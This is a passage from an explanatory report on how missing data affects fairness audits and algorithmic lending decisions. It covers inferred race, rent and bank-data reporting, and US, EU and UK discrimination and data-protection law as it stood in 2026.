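| Blood sugar (HbA1c) test | 4.8 | 1.3 |

Patients whose data were delayed were older and less healthy, so the early data usually made every group's rates too low. Much of this error cancelled when the researchers compared groups. For example, early blood sugar testing rates were 5.3 points too low for both Black and White patients, so the gap between them hardly changed. Delays were less common among Hispanic patients and slightly more common among White patients.

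Errors were larger in smaller populations. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension between Hispanic patients and Asian or Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than 5 points. In individual practices, 13 percent of the estimated rates were wrong by more than 10 points. Inferring missing race data from first names, surnames and addresses significantly improved the estimates of the gaps for only three of the six measures. The study left out the roughly 11 percent of patients whose race never became available, so it doesn't measure the errors that including them would add.

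### Varying the assumptions

Sensitivity analysis means repeating a calculation under different assumptions about the missing values and reporting how much the answer changes. In the example of the lender with missing incomes, the weighted estimate used an assumed error rate of 30 percent for the 500 self-employed people in group B with incomplete records, the same rate as for those with complete records. If the incomes are missing not at random (MNAR), the true rate for people with incomplete records could differ. If that rate is e, group B's overall error rate is (70 + 500e) / 1,000.

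| Assumed error rate on B's incomplete records | Error rate for B | Difference from A |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | −2 points |
| 14% | 14% | 0 |
| 30% | 22% | 8 points |
| 50% | 32% | 18 points |

The table keeps group A's error rate at 14 percent because the blanks in that group's records are haphazard. The disparity disappears only if the model's error rate on group B's incomplete records is 14 percent or lower, which is less than half its error rate for self-employed people with complete records. Without assumptions about either group's incomplete records, the difference in error rates could be anywhere from −50 to 50 percentage points.

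Wastvedt and colleagues developed a similar analysis for inferred race. Suppose an auditor wants a group's false negative rate, the share of its sick patients whom an algorithm misses. Let F be the rate for all patients and W the weighted estimate for the group. The error in W is

[F(1 − W)ε − W(1 − F)ε′] / q,

where q is the group's share of all sick patients. The auditor doesn't know ε and ε′, which are the average errors in the group probabilities among the patients the algorithm missed and those it caught. If F and W are both 30 percent and q is 20 percent, letting ε and ε′ each vary between −0.02 and 0.02 gives a range of 25.8 to 34.2 percent for the true rate. If ε and ε′ are equal, the errors cancel. For a group that makes up only 5 percent of sick patients, the same errors could shift the rate by 17 points.

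The researchers applied this to an algorithm that predicts osteoporosis in women on Medicare. When they assumed that errors in inferred race were unrelated to the algorithm's errors, some differences in false positive rates remained even with large errors in the race probabilities. When they assumed the two were perfectly related and the race probabilities were off by 20 percent, the ranges for all four groups overlapped. The researchers consider the first assumption more realistic. However, the two kinds of error may be related, because the outcome is a diagnosis, and access to diagnosis may differ between neighbourhoods, which also affect the inferred races. The researchers left out Asian American and multiracial patients because they lacked reliable osteoporosis rates for these groups.

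### What an audit should publish

For each group, auditors should report how many people applied or were eligible, and what share of them received no prediction. They should count people without a prediction in the denominator of each selection rate, because otherwise they can miss the algorithmic exclusion that Tucker describes.

The audit should also report how often features and outcomes are missing for each group, and give separate error rates for complete and incomplete records. People whose group is unknown should have their own row in the results, since leaving them out could hide a high rate of refusals. If the auditor inferred the group attribute, the audit should name the method and cutoff, and give the range of possible disparities beside any single estimate.

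*Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026) evaluates a system that helps decide whether a health insurer will approve a treatment in advance. The audit kept people with missing demographic data in an "Unknown" category, then repeated the analysis without them. The results for sex, age and socioeconomic status barely changed, while those for race became less certain. This is a useful check, but neither analysis tests what would happen if people with unknown demographics differed from the rest in unrecorded ways.

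Auditors should also report the date of their demographic data and repeat the audit as more data arrive. Gosciak and colleagues warn that providers could otherwise benefit, deliberately or not, from an audit done before the missing records come in.

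## Collecting the missing information, and its costs

The most direct remedy for missing data is to collect it. The argument for doing so has four premises: the missing facts exist, the organisation can obtain them, they would improve decisions about the people whose records lack them, and the improvement is worth the cost and intrusion. Much of the evidence comes from lending, where US companies and regulators have tried to add rent payments and bank-account records to credit files.

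### Whether the facts exist

Someone who has never borrowed has no repayment history, so a lender needs a substitute, usually called alternative data. The Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025) separates financial information, such as rent payments, overdrafts and regular deposits, from other information, such as a person's education or type of smartphone. It describes financial information as more promising, partly because it is clearly connected to repayment.

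At least half of the people without a credit score probably have a bank account. Zhao and Cochran (2025), in *Advancing the Credit Ecosystem*, cite a survey in which 6.4 percent of US adults had no account. In 2020, 12.5 percent had no credit score. Even if everyone without an account also lacked a score, about 16 million people without a score would have an account that a lender could examine. Zhao and Cochran estimate 18 to 40 million, but they use the agency's uncorrected figures for 2010, when more people lacked a score.

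### Whether a lender can get them

Companies that hold the missing information may have reasons not to share it. According to *Buy Now, Pay Later* (2026), most US lenders that let shoppers pay in instalments don't report their loans to credit bureaus, although they may report missed payments. Customers who repay on time therefore build no credit history that way. A lender that began reporting alone would risk losing customers to other lenders, which use credit-bureau data to find new ones.

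Rent payments are also mostly absent from credit files. *Building Credit with Rent Data* (Toh, 2026) cites a survey in which 13 percent of renters had their rent reported to credit bureaus in 2025.

Cost is another obstacle. The Federal Reserve calculated that a $500 loan repaid in three instalments at 36 percent a year earns about $30, too little to pay an employee to study the applicant's bank statements. Software has made such checks cheaper, but the data can still be expensive, unreliable or badly organised.

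### Rent payments

The Urban Institute, a research organisation, tested rent reporting in a randomized trial with 269 tenants of six subsidized properties. The trial reported only on-time payments, and only for tenants who chose to take part. It began reporting one group's payments immediately. It began reporting the other group's four months later, according to GlobeSt's *Rent Reporting Emerges as a Must-Have Amenity for Credit-Conscious Renters* (2025).

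According to *Rent Reporting Can Positively Impact Credit Visibility and Credit Scores Among Renters* (Harati, 2025), reporting rent payments made tenants 12 percentage points more likely to have a credit score, and seemed to make them 25 percent more likely to have a score above about 600. The trial was small and short, and pandemic aid for renters may have affected it. It also did not test what happens when landlords report late payments.

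Toh used a 2024 Federal Reserve survey to project the effects on all US renters. The survey did not include credit files, so Toh classed renters as having high scores if they rated their own credit good or excellent, and as having low scores or none if they did not. Renters counted as having unmet credit needs if they had been refused credit or offered less than they asked for, had wanted credit but not applied, or had used expensive alternatives such as payday loans.

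| | Low or no score, no missed rent | Low or no score, some missed rent | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renters with unmet credit needs | 48% | 31% | 21% |
| Other renters | 40% | 9% | 51% |
| All renters | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| Likely effect of reporting | Large gain | Small gain or a loss | Little change |

Renters with unmet credit needs are the most likely to gain, but they are also more than three times as likely as other renters to be in the group that could lose. They would lose mainly if landlords reported late payments as well as on-time ones. The projection probably overstates the gains, because some low scores come from long records of missed payments rather than too little data. Toh also notes that in earlier studies many renters still had poor scores after their rent was added.

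The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, warns in *Even the Catch-22s Come with Catch-22s* (2022, updated 2024) that rent reporting could cost people their homes. Many landlords check credit reports and reject anyone who has ever paid rent late. Tenants who lawfully withhold rent because their heating is broken could also get a bad record. The group cites an Urban Institute finding that 45 percent of Black renters missed or were late on at least one rent payment in the year from July 2020. Its evidence that reporting causes homelessness is one lawyer's account of about ten people in a shelter, which shows the harm can occur but not how often.

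Reporting only on-time payments reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. It leaves gaps in the new data, and a landlord may assume that a month with no payment on file was a month of unpaid rent.

Utility bills raise a similar problem. Bakker and colleagues found serious late payments more often among Black Americans than among White Americans, and many of those payments were for utilities. Adding on-time payments could help people who pay regularly, but adding more late ones could widen that gap.

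### Bank-account data

Zhao and Cochran combined credit-bureau records with bank-account data and compared models' predictions with outcomes on credit accounts opened in 2018 and 2019. The study received funding from two lenders, JPMorgan Chase and Capital One. The table shows the share of each group that a lender would approve if it used a logistic regression and accepted a default risk of up to 3 percent.

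| Consumers | Credit-bureau data only | With bank data added |
|---|---|---|
| Income of $51,000 or less | 40.3% | 38.5% |
| Income above $51,000 | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Black and Hispanic | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| White | 69.0% | 69.6% |
| Recent negative record, such as a debt in collection | 8.5% | 9.6% |

Adding bank data widened the gap between income groups from 29.6 to 32.3 percentage points, even though predictions for low-income consumers became slightly more accurate. Zhao and Cochran point out that the model with bank data also approved fewer low-income people who went on to default. But at the 5 percent default rate in their low-income sample, it would approve about 177 fewer people in every 10,000, and only about 6 of them would have defaulted.

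Switching to a machine-learning model helped low-income consumers more. The model approved 43.0 percent of them using credit-bureau data alone and 42.0 percent with bank data added. These results fit Blattner and Nelson's simulation, in which more precise scores barely raised approvals for low-income mortgage applicants.

The study provides little evidence about the people whom bank data might help most, because it included only about 2,000 people without a credit score, too few to give reliable results. Across the whole sample, the better of two models that used only bank data had an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.87 for a standard credit score. An AUC of 0.80 would be a large improvement for someone about whom a lender otherwise knows nothing, if the model works as well for people without scores. The Federal Reserve warns that many such models have not been through a full business cycle,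 so their accuracy in a recession is unknown.

Evidence from Germany is more encouraging. Nam (2023) studied applicants to a large online lender and found that those with lower credit scores were more likely to share their bank data. The Philadelphia Fed's *Who Benefits When Banks Must Share Your Data?* reports that applicants who shared their data were 40 percent more likely to get a loan than similar applicants who did not, and paid lower interest. Applicants with the lowest scores gained less.

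The same article describes a British rule that lets businesses with annual sales of up to £25 million require their banks to share their data. These businesses became 25 percent more likely than larger ones to start borrowing from a nonbank lender. But the benefits went mainly to firms that already had good access to credit.

### Asking for the most useful fact

An organisation can reduce the cost of collection by asking only for facts that might change its decision. Suppose a lender approves applicants with at least an 85 percent chance of repaying, and it estimates one applicant's chance at 80 percent. Her rent record is equally likely to raise this estimate to 95 percent or lower it to 65. A letter from her employer would move it only to 82 or 78. The lender should ask for the rent record and not the letter, because only the rent record could change its decision.

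*Fair Allocation through Selective Information Acquisition* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2019) works out which applicants a lender should check when checks and loans come out of the same budget. In its example, a lender has $2,000 and 13 applicants. Each loan costs $400 and each check costs $50. Five applicants have long credit histories, and a loan to any of them is worth $750 to society. The other eight have no formal history. A loan is worth $1,000 for about half of these eight and nothing for the rest, so the average is $500. A check would show which group an applicant is in.

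| Whom the lender checks | Cost of checks | Loans | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | 5, all to people with long histories | $3,750 |
| The eight without histories | $400 | 4, all to people without histories | $4,000 |

Checking is worthwhile here only if it costs less than about $67 a person. At that price, a dollar spent on checks and the resulting loans produces as much value as a dollar lent to people with long histories. The calculation also leaves out the time and privacy applicants give up to provide the extra documents. If that loss is worth more than about $31 to each of the eight, the total gain of $250 disappears.

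The example also shows that better information can move loans between groups. Every loan goes to someone with a long history if the lender makes no checks, but none does if it makes them. A lender that objects to either result can set a minimum value that each group must receive, and Cai and colleagues' algorithm then finds the best plan that meets it.

### Dividing a budget between groups

*Active Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (Noriega-Campero, Bakker and colleagues, 2018) uses extra questions to make error rates more equal. Suppose a welfare agency can ask an average of six questions per household, and its model makes more mistakes about rural households than urban ones. If the two groups are the same size, the agency could ask each urban household four questions and each rural household eight.

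The agency could also vary the number of facts it collects from person to person. It would start with a few facts, then keep asking for the one likely to change the prediction most. It would stop when the prediction was clear enough or further answers were unlikely to help.

The researchers tested both approaches on four public datasets, including a survey of 70,305 Mexican households, and compared them with an older method that equalizes error rates by deciding some cases at random in the group that the model predicts better. With the same average number of questions, the new approaches generally made fewer errors, and individual budgets tended to do better than group budgets. But on the Adult data, no division of the questions achieved equalized odds between White and non-White people.

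The method needs complete records for training, which is a serious limitation when missing data is the problem. A lender that has never seen the rent records of people with thin credit files cannot know how informative those records are. Cai and colleagues suggest learning this by first checking a small random sample of applicants.

### Privacy and the burden of proof

*Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021) argues that collecting more data about disadvantaged groups increases surveillance of groups that already face more of it. In the dispute over Allegheny County's child welfare tool, for example, critics complained that the county knew too much about poor families relative to others. Collecting private treatment records about richer families would even out the data but would also extend the surveillance to more people.

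Some people have sparse records because they need to hide. Tucker lists survivors of domestic violence who use false names among the people whom algorithms exclude. Linking a survivor's records could get her a credit score, but it could also help an abuser find her.

Consent offers limited protection. Bank transactions can reveal a person's income, habits and private life, and *The Double-Edged Sword of Big Data and Information Technology for the Disadvantaged* (2023) argues that even motivated people struggle to weigh such risks against an immediate benefit. Refusing to share data can also reduce an applicant's chance of approval. In Nam's data, according to the Philadelphia Fed, women and older people were less likely to share. When a large fraction of applicants in a group shared their data, approval rates fell moderately for those who did not.

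*Open Banking* (He, Huang and Zhou, 2022) shows that voluntary data sharing could in theory leave every borrower worse off. This can happen if the data give one type of lender so large an advantage that it no longer faces much competition and can raise its interest rates. Borrowers cannot fully protect themselves by refusing to share, because lenders draw conclusions from the refusal.

Targeted questions also put the burden of proof on people with thin records, who must supply documents that other applicants do not need. *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?* (2019) proposes in response that an organisation can ask everyone for the same extra facts, but some people would still have to do more work to provide them. A salaried employee can download a payslip in a minute, while someone paid in cash may need months of receipts. Asking everyone can also waste the budget. If Cai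 and colleagues' lender checked all 13 applicants, it would have $1,350 left, enough for only three loans worth a total of $3,000, which is less than it would achieve by checking nobody.

### When the data cannot be had

An organisation that cannot get the missing facts, or decides that it should not, can withhold a prediction and send the case to an employee. This will usually happen more often to people with sparse records. In the earlier example of two equally creditworthy groups, the lender's information about group B was noisier. Suppose the lender keeps its cutoff of 0.5, decides a case automatically only when it is at least 80 percent sure which side of the cutoff the applicant is on, and refers the rest. It then refers 28 percent of group A and 52 percent of group B, and immediately approves 16 percent of group A but only 5 percent of group B.

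Figures from one company weakly support this. TechRound reports that at Zuto, a British car-finance firm, applicants aged 18 to 20 were almost twice as likely as those in other age groups to fail automated credit checks in August 2025, and that manual reviews became less common with age. The figures don't show how many applicants referred for manual review got a loan, or whether referrals differed by race or income.

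Referring an application to an employee helps if the employee can learn something new, for example by phoning a landlord. An employee who sees only the same thin file has no better basis for a decision than the model, and the applicant waits longer.

A third option is to decide in the applicant's favour when information is missing. How much this costs depends on the decision. On the $500 loan described above, one borrower who repays nothing cancels the interest from 16 others, so a lender that approved everyone without a record would lose money unless more than 94 percent of them repaid. This policy would also give people with bad records a reason to hide them. A smaller first loan limits the loss when a borrower doesn't repay and gives the borrower a chance to build a record.

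Favourable defaults are easier to justify when the decision is whether to investigate someone. Allegheny County's staff investigated reports without a score less often than scored reports. A child welfare agency that never investigated unscored reports would spare some families an unnecessary visit, but it would also miss children in danger.

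## When a disparity caused by missing data counts as discrimination

A lender may score an applicant lower instead of obtaining a missing fact. Whether this is discrimination depends on the definition. Moral and legal definitions differ, and the US legal definition changed in 2026.

Suppose that the earlier lender's model has a single missingness indicator for payslips, and that group B is an ethnic minority. Of 1,000 applicants in each group, 100 in A and 400 in B have no payslip. Most of the 100 in A have lost their jobs, and 40 of them would default. Most of the 400 in B have steady work that pays cash, and 60 of the 400 would default. The lender refuses all 500, including 340 people from group B who would have repaid. It approves the remaining 90 percent of group A and 60 percent of group B.

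### The moral case against the lender

The first premise is that the applicant did not cause the gap in her data. A woman whose employer pays her in cash cannot produce a payslip, so refusing her a loan for lacking one penalizes her for something outside her control. The premise does not hold for applicants who hide a payslip because it shows a low wage. Even where it holds, it is not enough to establish discrimination, because a lender can refuse someone who lost her job through a factory closure without discriminating against her.

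The second premise is that the gap comes from past exclusion. Members of group B may work for cash because formal employers turned them away. The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a reason not to make an earlier injustice worse, even if someone else committed it. A banker who moved from Zurich last month may also have an empty American credit file, but nobody wronged the banker, so Hellman's argument does not apply.

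The third premise is that the lender could do otherwise at reasonable cost. Because one default costs this lender about as much as 4.6 good loans earn, lending to the 400 people in group B would earn it as much, after defaults, as about 67 good loans. If bank statements would separate cash workers from people who have lost their jobs, the lender would gain by asking all 500 for statements, as long as each request cost less than about 13 percent of the profit on one good loan. If that profit is $300, the limit is $40. Fairness might require the lender to spend more, but it cannot use cost as a defense if each request costs less than $40.

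If all three premises hold, the lender adds to a wrong that its applicants have already suffered, when it could cheaply avoid doing so. In *Faces of Inequality*, Sophia Moreau (2020) treats the fault in such cases as a kind of negligence. On this view, the lender is at fault because it gave these applicants' interests too little weight, even if it never disliked group B or thought about it.

### The lender's defense

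The lender can answer that two applicants with the same file get the same decision, whatever their group. People without payslips do default twice as often as people with them, and the lender did not make anyone work for cash.

The first part of this defense is weaker than it sounds, because a missing payslip is a much worse sign in group A than in group B. The lender treats the two groups the same because its records do not distinguish them. That is a fair excuse if the lender could not have known about this difference, but a poor one if it has seen the default rates and changed nothing.

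The second part matters more for deciding who should pay. If employers excluded group B, they may owe its members more than a lender does, and so may a government that allowed the exclusion. A small lender could reasonably object to paying the whole cost of repairing the labour market, but that objection is weak when applied to a check that covers its own cost.

Some philosophers would not call the lender's conduct discrimination even if it is unjust. In *Justice and the Politics of Difference*, Iris Marion Young (1990) reserved the word "discrimination" for intentional and explicit policies of exclusion or preference, and discussed other kinds of group disadvantage as oppression. In *Born Free and Equal?*, Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen (2014) ties discrimination to socially salient groups, which affect how people deal with each other in many areas of life. People without payslips are not such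 a group but ethnic groups are, so the complaint against the lender must rest on the rule's effect on group B.

### Judging individuals by statistics

Another complaint is that the lender judges each cash worker by other people's records. This is a form of statistical discrimination, although the lender generalizes about people without payslips rather than about an ethnic group.

Frederick Schauer (2003), in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes*, points out that generalizing is unavoidable. A lender that reads a payslip also assumes that the applicant will behave like past borrowers with similar pay. Treating people as individuals must therefore be compatible with using statistics. Benjamin Eidelson (2015), in *Discrimination and Disrespect*, proposes that it means giving reasonable weight to evidence of how people have shaped their own lives, where that evidence is relevant and reasonably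 available. A year of rent paid on time is such evidence. A lender that refuses to look at it does not treat the applicant as an individual, but a lender can deny the loan without disrespect if it asked for such evidence and found none.

Lippert-Rasmussen instead explains the wrong of discrimination by the harm it does. On that account, the harm to the 340 repayers is a reason against the lender's policy. But ignoring the blank would also do harm, because the lender would approve all 500 people, and 100 of them would default and damage their credit records. Asking for bank statements does less harm than either policy, unless the request itself is a heavy burden.

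### Direct discrimination and disparate impact

Kleinberg and colleagues describe US discrimination law as addressing two problems, disparate treatment and disparate impact. Disparate treatment, which European lawyers call direct discrimination, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact, which they call indirect discrimination, arises when a rule that does not mention the characteristic has a markedly worse effect on one group and the organisation cannot justify it.

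The main US law on discrimination in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B and interprets the regulation in its *Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, last amended effective July 21, 2026. One of the commentary's examples of disparate treatment, which does not require conscious intent, is a lender that requires more documents from a minority applicant than from a similar nonminority applicant.

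The payslip rule is not direct discrimination, because the lender applies it to both groups. It would be direct discrimination if loan officers waived the rule for people in group A, or if the lender had chosen it to keep group B out.

Many people have sparse records for reasons other than a protected characteristic. Low income is not a protected characteristic under ECOA or the UK's Equality Act, although ECOA protects people whose income comes from public assistance.

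### Proving disparate impact with incomplete records

*What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas, 2024) describes the three steps of a disparate impact case in the United States. First, the plaintiff shows a disparity between groups. The defendant may then show that the practice serves a legitimate business goal. The plaintiff can still win by identifying a less discriminatory alternative, a practice that would serve the goal equally well with a smaller disparity.

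Missing data can hide the disparity at the first step. For most loans other than mortgages, an expert must infer the applicants' race, with the errors described earlier. The count of applicants can also be wrong. If the lender closed the 500 applications without payslips as incomplete instead of refusing them, it would have approved every application it decided in both groups. Mortgage lenders must report the applications they close as incomplete, so outsiders can count them. Tucker's proposal to regulate algorithmic exclusion would make such cases count more widely.

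At the second step, the lender in the example can show that borrowers without payslips default at a rate of 20 percent and others at 10 percent, but only if it has lent to people without payslips before. If it has always refused them, it has no repayment records for them, so neither it nor its critics can show whether the rule works. Even with those records, the critics need to know each borrower's group to discover that the 20 percent is an average of 40 percent in one group and 15 percent in the other.

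Research on less discriminatory alternatives relies on model multiplicity, which means that many models can be equally accurate overall and yet select different people. A lender can therefore often find one with a smaller disparity. Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the best such model is computationally intractable in the worst case. But they also found that generating many models at random sometimes reduced the disparity on new data without worsening performance.

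They also showed why a court cannot judge an alternative by its measured results alone. Suppose someone proposes a model that approves everyone in the lender's old data who repaid, nobody who defaulted, and every recent applicant. It is perfectly accurate on the old data and has no disparity on the recent applicants, but it would be useless to a lender because it has only memorized the answers. Practitioners normally catch this by testing a model on data its developer never saw. But in a lawsuit both sides have seen the data, and nobody knows whether the refused applicants would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues conclude that courts need a standard of reasonableness that accounts for how complex the proposed model is compared with the original.

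Multiplicity helps less when data are missing. If the 500 applicants without payslips have otherwise identical records, every model that does not use their ethnicity must give them all the same score. The promising alternative is to collect bank statements, which changes the data as well as the model. Laufer and colleagues set aside challenges to the dataset, although they note that a real lawsuit could include one. The person suing would then have to show that bank statements predict repayment among people the lender has never approved and whose statements it has never seen.

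### Why filling blanks by group can be unlawful

Jeong and colleagues suggested imputing missing values separately for each group where the law allows it. US lending law mostly does not. Under the CFPB's commentary, a statistically sound scoring system may use age, as long as it does not count against applicants aged 62 or over, but may not use any other protected characteristic. A lender that filled in missing incomes with one value for Black applicants and another for White applicants would be using race to set the score, apparently even if the estimates were more accurate for both groups.

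The table shows how the commentary applies to four versions of the payslip rule, assuming that bank statements would sort applicants about as well as ethnicity does.

| Treatment of a missing payslip | Approved, group A | Approved, group B | Likely position under Regulation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator for everyone | 90% | 60% | Allowed, unless the lender chose it as a proxy for ethnicity |
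| A separate indicator for each ethnic group | 90% | 100% | Barred |
| Bank statements requested only from group B | 90% | 100% | Barred |
| Bank statements requested from everyone without a payslip | 90% | 100% | Allowed, with the caution below |

The second and third rows are barred even though group B does better under them than under the first. The caution about the last row comes from the commentary's new wording, which extends the ban to neutral criteria that work as proxies for protected characteristics if a lender designed them "with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" based on those characteristics. A lender that adopts bank statements because they predict repayment should be safe, but one that describes its purpose in internal documents as raising approvals for a particular ethnic group may not be.

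Lenders have made a similar point in court. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) reports the association's argument that the state's rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. Lenders do face a dilemma where only group membership separates reliable from unreliable applicants, but not in the payslip case, where the reason for the blank separates them nearly as well.

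European law also restricts the use of group averages. In the *Test-Achats* case (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that let insurers charge men and women different prices based on accurate statistics. Using an applicant's sex to estimate a missing value is open to the same objection.

Before 2026, a US lender could sometimes use race as an explicit criterion in a special purpose credit programme, which offers loans to people who would otherwise not get them. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, lenders can no longer use race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. They can still address thin credit files directly by designing programmes for people with little credit experience, or for people whose past lenders do not report to credit bureaus.

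### US law on disparate impact in lending

For almost fifty years, Regulation B provided that a lending rule could be unlawful because of its effects. The Federal Reserve Board adopted this "effects test" in 1977, relying on congressional reports from when Congress extended ECOA to cover race. The Senate report said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives.

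The CFPB removed the test in *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22 that took effect on July 21. The agency reasons that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court has found in other discrimination laws. It acknowledges that the congressional reports support the opposite reading and that the Supreme Court has never decided the question. The law firm Greenberg Traurig considers it unclear whether courts will agree with the agency (*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*). Since a 2024 Supreme Court ruling, judges no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

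On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It was the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. A victory might not help people whom lenders refuse in the meantime, because ECOA protects lenders that follow an official interpretation in good faith, even if a court later finds it invalid.

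Other federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, have also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims, as Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*.

How far the law protects the woman who is paid in cash now depends on what she wants to buy and where she lives. If she wants a car loan, federal regulators will not treat the payslip rule as discrimination unless the lender intended it as a proxy. If she wants a mortgage, she can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, which the Supreme Court held in 2015 allows disparate impact claims. State law may also protect her, as New Jersey's rule does if it survives the lenders' challenge.

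### US law on incomplete applications and refusals

Regulation B also governs how a lender handles information missing from an application, whether or not a disparity results. A lender may decide what information it requires, but it must use reasonable diligence to collect it. For example, if it needs a telephone number to verify an applicant's job, it should contact the applicant promptly.

If a lender has too little information to decide and the applicant could supply what is missing, the lender may refuse the application as incomplete or send a notice asking for the rest. It normally has 30 days to do either. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, explains that an applicant who replies in time is entitled to a new evaluation. The lender may refuse for incompleteness only when it lacks information "that the applicant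 can provide", which does not seem to include the credit history of someone who has never borrowed.

The lender in the example had enough information to decide, since its model produced a score. In that case, the commentary forbids the lender to give missing information as the reason for refusal. But it also requires a lender that uses a scoring system to disclose every principal factor behind a refusal, and here the principal factor was the missing payslip. The two rules are hard to follow together when a model uses a missingness indicator. The lender might state that it could not verify the applicant's income, which is accurate and avoids the word "incomplete".

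Even an accurate notice may not tell an applicant how to supply the missing information. The lender has to name the factor but doesn't have to explain how it counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Someone who reads "income verification" may not realize that three bank statements would have changed the decision.

Two further rules protect people with certain gaps in their records. If an applicant asks, a lender must consider credit history that no bureau reported, provided it is of a type the lender considers when a bureau does report it. A person who repaid an unreported instalment loan could use this rule. A lender must also judge income from part-time work, child support, retirement benefits or public assistance by the applicant's own circumstances, not by group statistics. If 30 percent of child support payments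 fail to arrive, for example, the lender still cannot discount every applicant's child support by 30 percent.

Applicants have a legal right to leave some information blank, such as alimony or child support. ECOA forbids discrimination against people who exercise their rights under federal consumer credit law in good faith, so a model that penalized applicants for doing so would arguably be unlawful even without any disparity between groups.

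### The EU's AI Act

The EU regulates the data behind a model more directly. Its AI Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the Act's current requirements for the data used to train, validate and test such systems. Developers must identify gaps in the data that prevent compliance and plan how to address them. They must also examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and take measures against any they find. The data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete.

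This wording does not ban missing values, but removing them does not by itself satisfy it. If a developer deletes every record with a blank, and group B had most of the blanks, the remaining dataset looks complete but may no longer be representative. Article 10 does not cover blanks in a new applicant's data, but a separate article requires organisations that use a high-risk system to ensure that the data they enter are relevant and representative, to the extent that they control those data.

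None of these duties applies to credit scoring yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards were late. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the group of systems that includes credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by December 2, 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly, so a lender could keep using an old payslip model for years.

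The same law makes auditing easier because its new Article 4a allows developers and users of AI systems to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, avoid sharing it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias. Article 4a does not allow them to use ethnicity to decide on a loan.

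### Equality and data protection law in the EU and UK

European law has its own test for discriminatory effects, independent of the American one. EU directives forbid indirect discrimination by race and sex in access to services, including loans. A rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage is unlawful unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The UK's Equality Act 2010 covers more characteristics and allows such a rule only if it is a "proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim".

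The UK Supreme Court's ruling in *Essop v Home Office* (2017) is especially helpful to people with incomplete records. The case concerned a promotion test that ethnic minority and older candidates failed more often, for reasons nobody could identify. The court held that the claimants had to prove the disadvantage but not its cause. A worker paid in cash who sued a lender in Britain would likewise not have to explain why group B has fewer payslips. The lender would have to justify its rule, and the court would ask whether a less harmful rule would have worked. The worker would still struggle to prove the disadvantage statistically, because European lenders rarely record ethnicity.

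The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the UK copied into its own law, requires personal data to be accurate and entitles people to have incomplete data completed, if necessary by adding a statement. The loan applicant with a fragment file could ask a credit bureau to join it to her main one. But the right depends on the purpose of the data, and it helps only people who know that something is missing. The right also does not clearly prohibit imputation. The UK's data protection regulator advises organisations to record inferences as estimates, so that nobody mistakes them for facts.

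Article 22 of the GDPR generally gives people in the EU the right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by software, with exceptions for contracts, consent and specific laws. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit bureau's score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. In February 2025 it ruled in a case against Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can demand a clear explanation of how the software used their data. A new consumer credit directive, whose rules were due to apply from November 20, 2026, adds a right to have an employee review an automated credit assessment.

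The UK has moved the other way. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with permission to automate most decisions, provided that the person affected can learn about the decision, comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. The stricter rule still applies to decisions that use sensitive data. The right to comment may be the most useful to the cash worker, since she can use it to explain why she has no payslip.

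### Disputes that came close

No leading case appears to address whether scoring people lower for missing data is discrimination when such gaps are more common in their group. Two older disputes are closer to this question than the 2026 lawsuits over Regulation B, which concern the rule itself and not any lender's data.

In Massachusetts, tenants with housing vouchers sued SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants. They argued that its score counted credit history but left out the fact that a voucher would pay much of their rent, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic applicants. SafeRent settled in 2024 for about $2.3 million without admitting wrongdoing, so no court ruled on whether the omission was unlawful. The score left out this fact for every voucher holder, so the case concerned an omitted feature rather than unevenly missing data.

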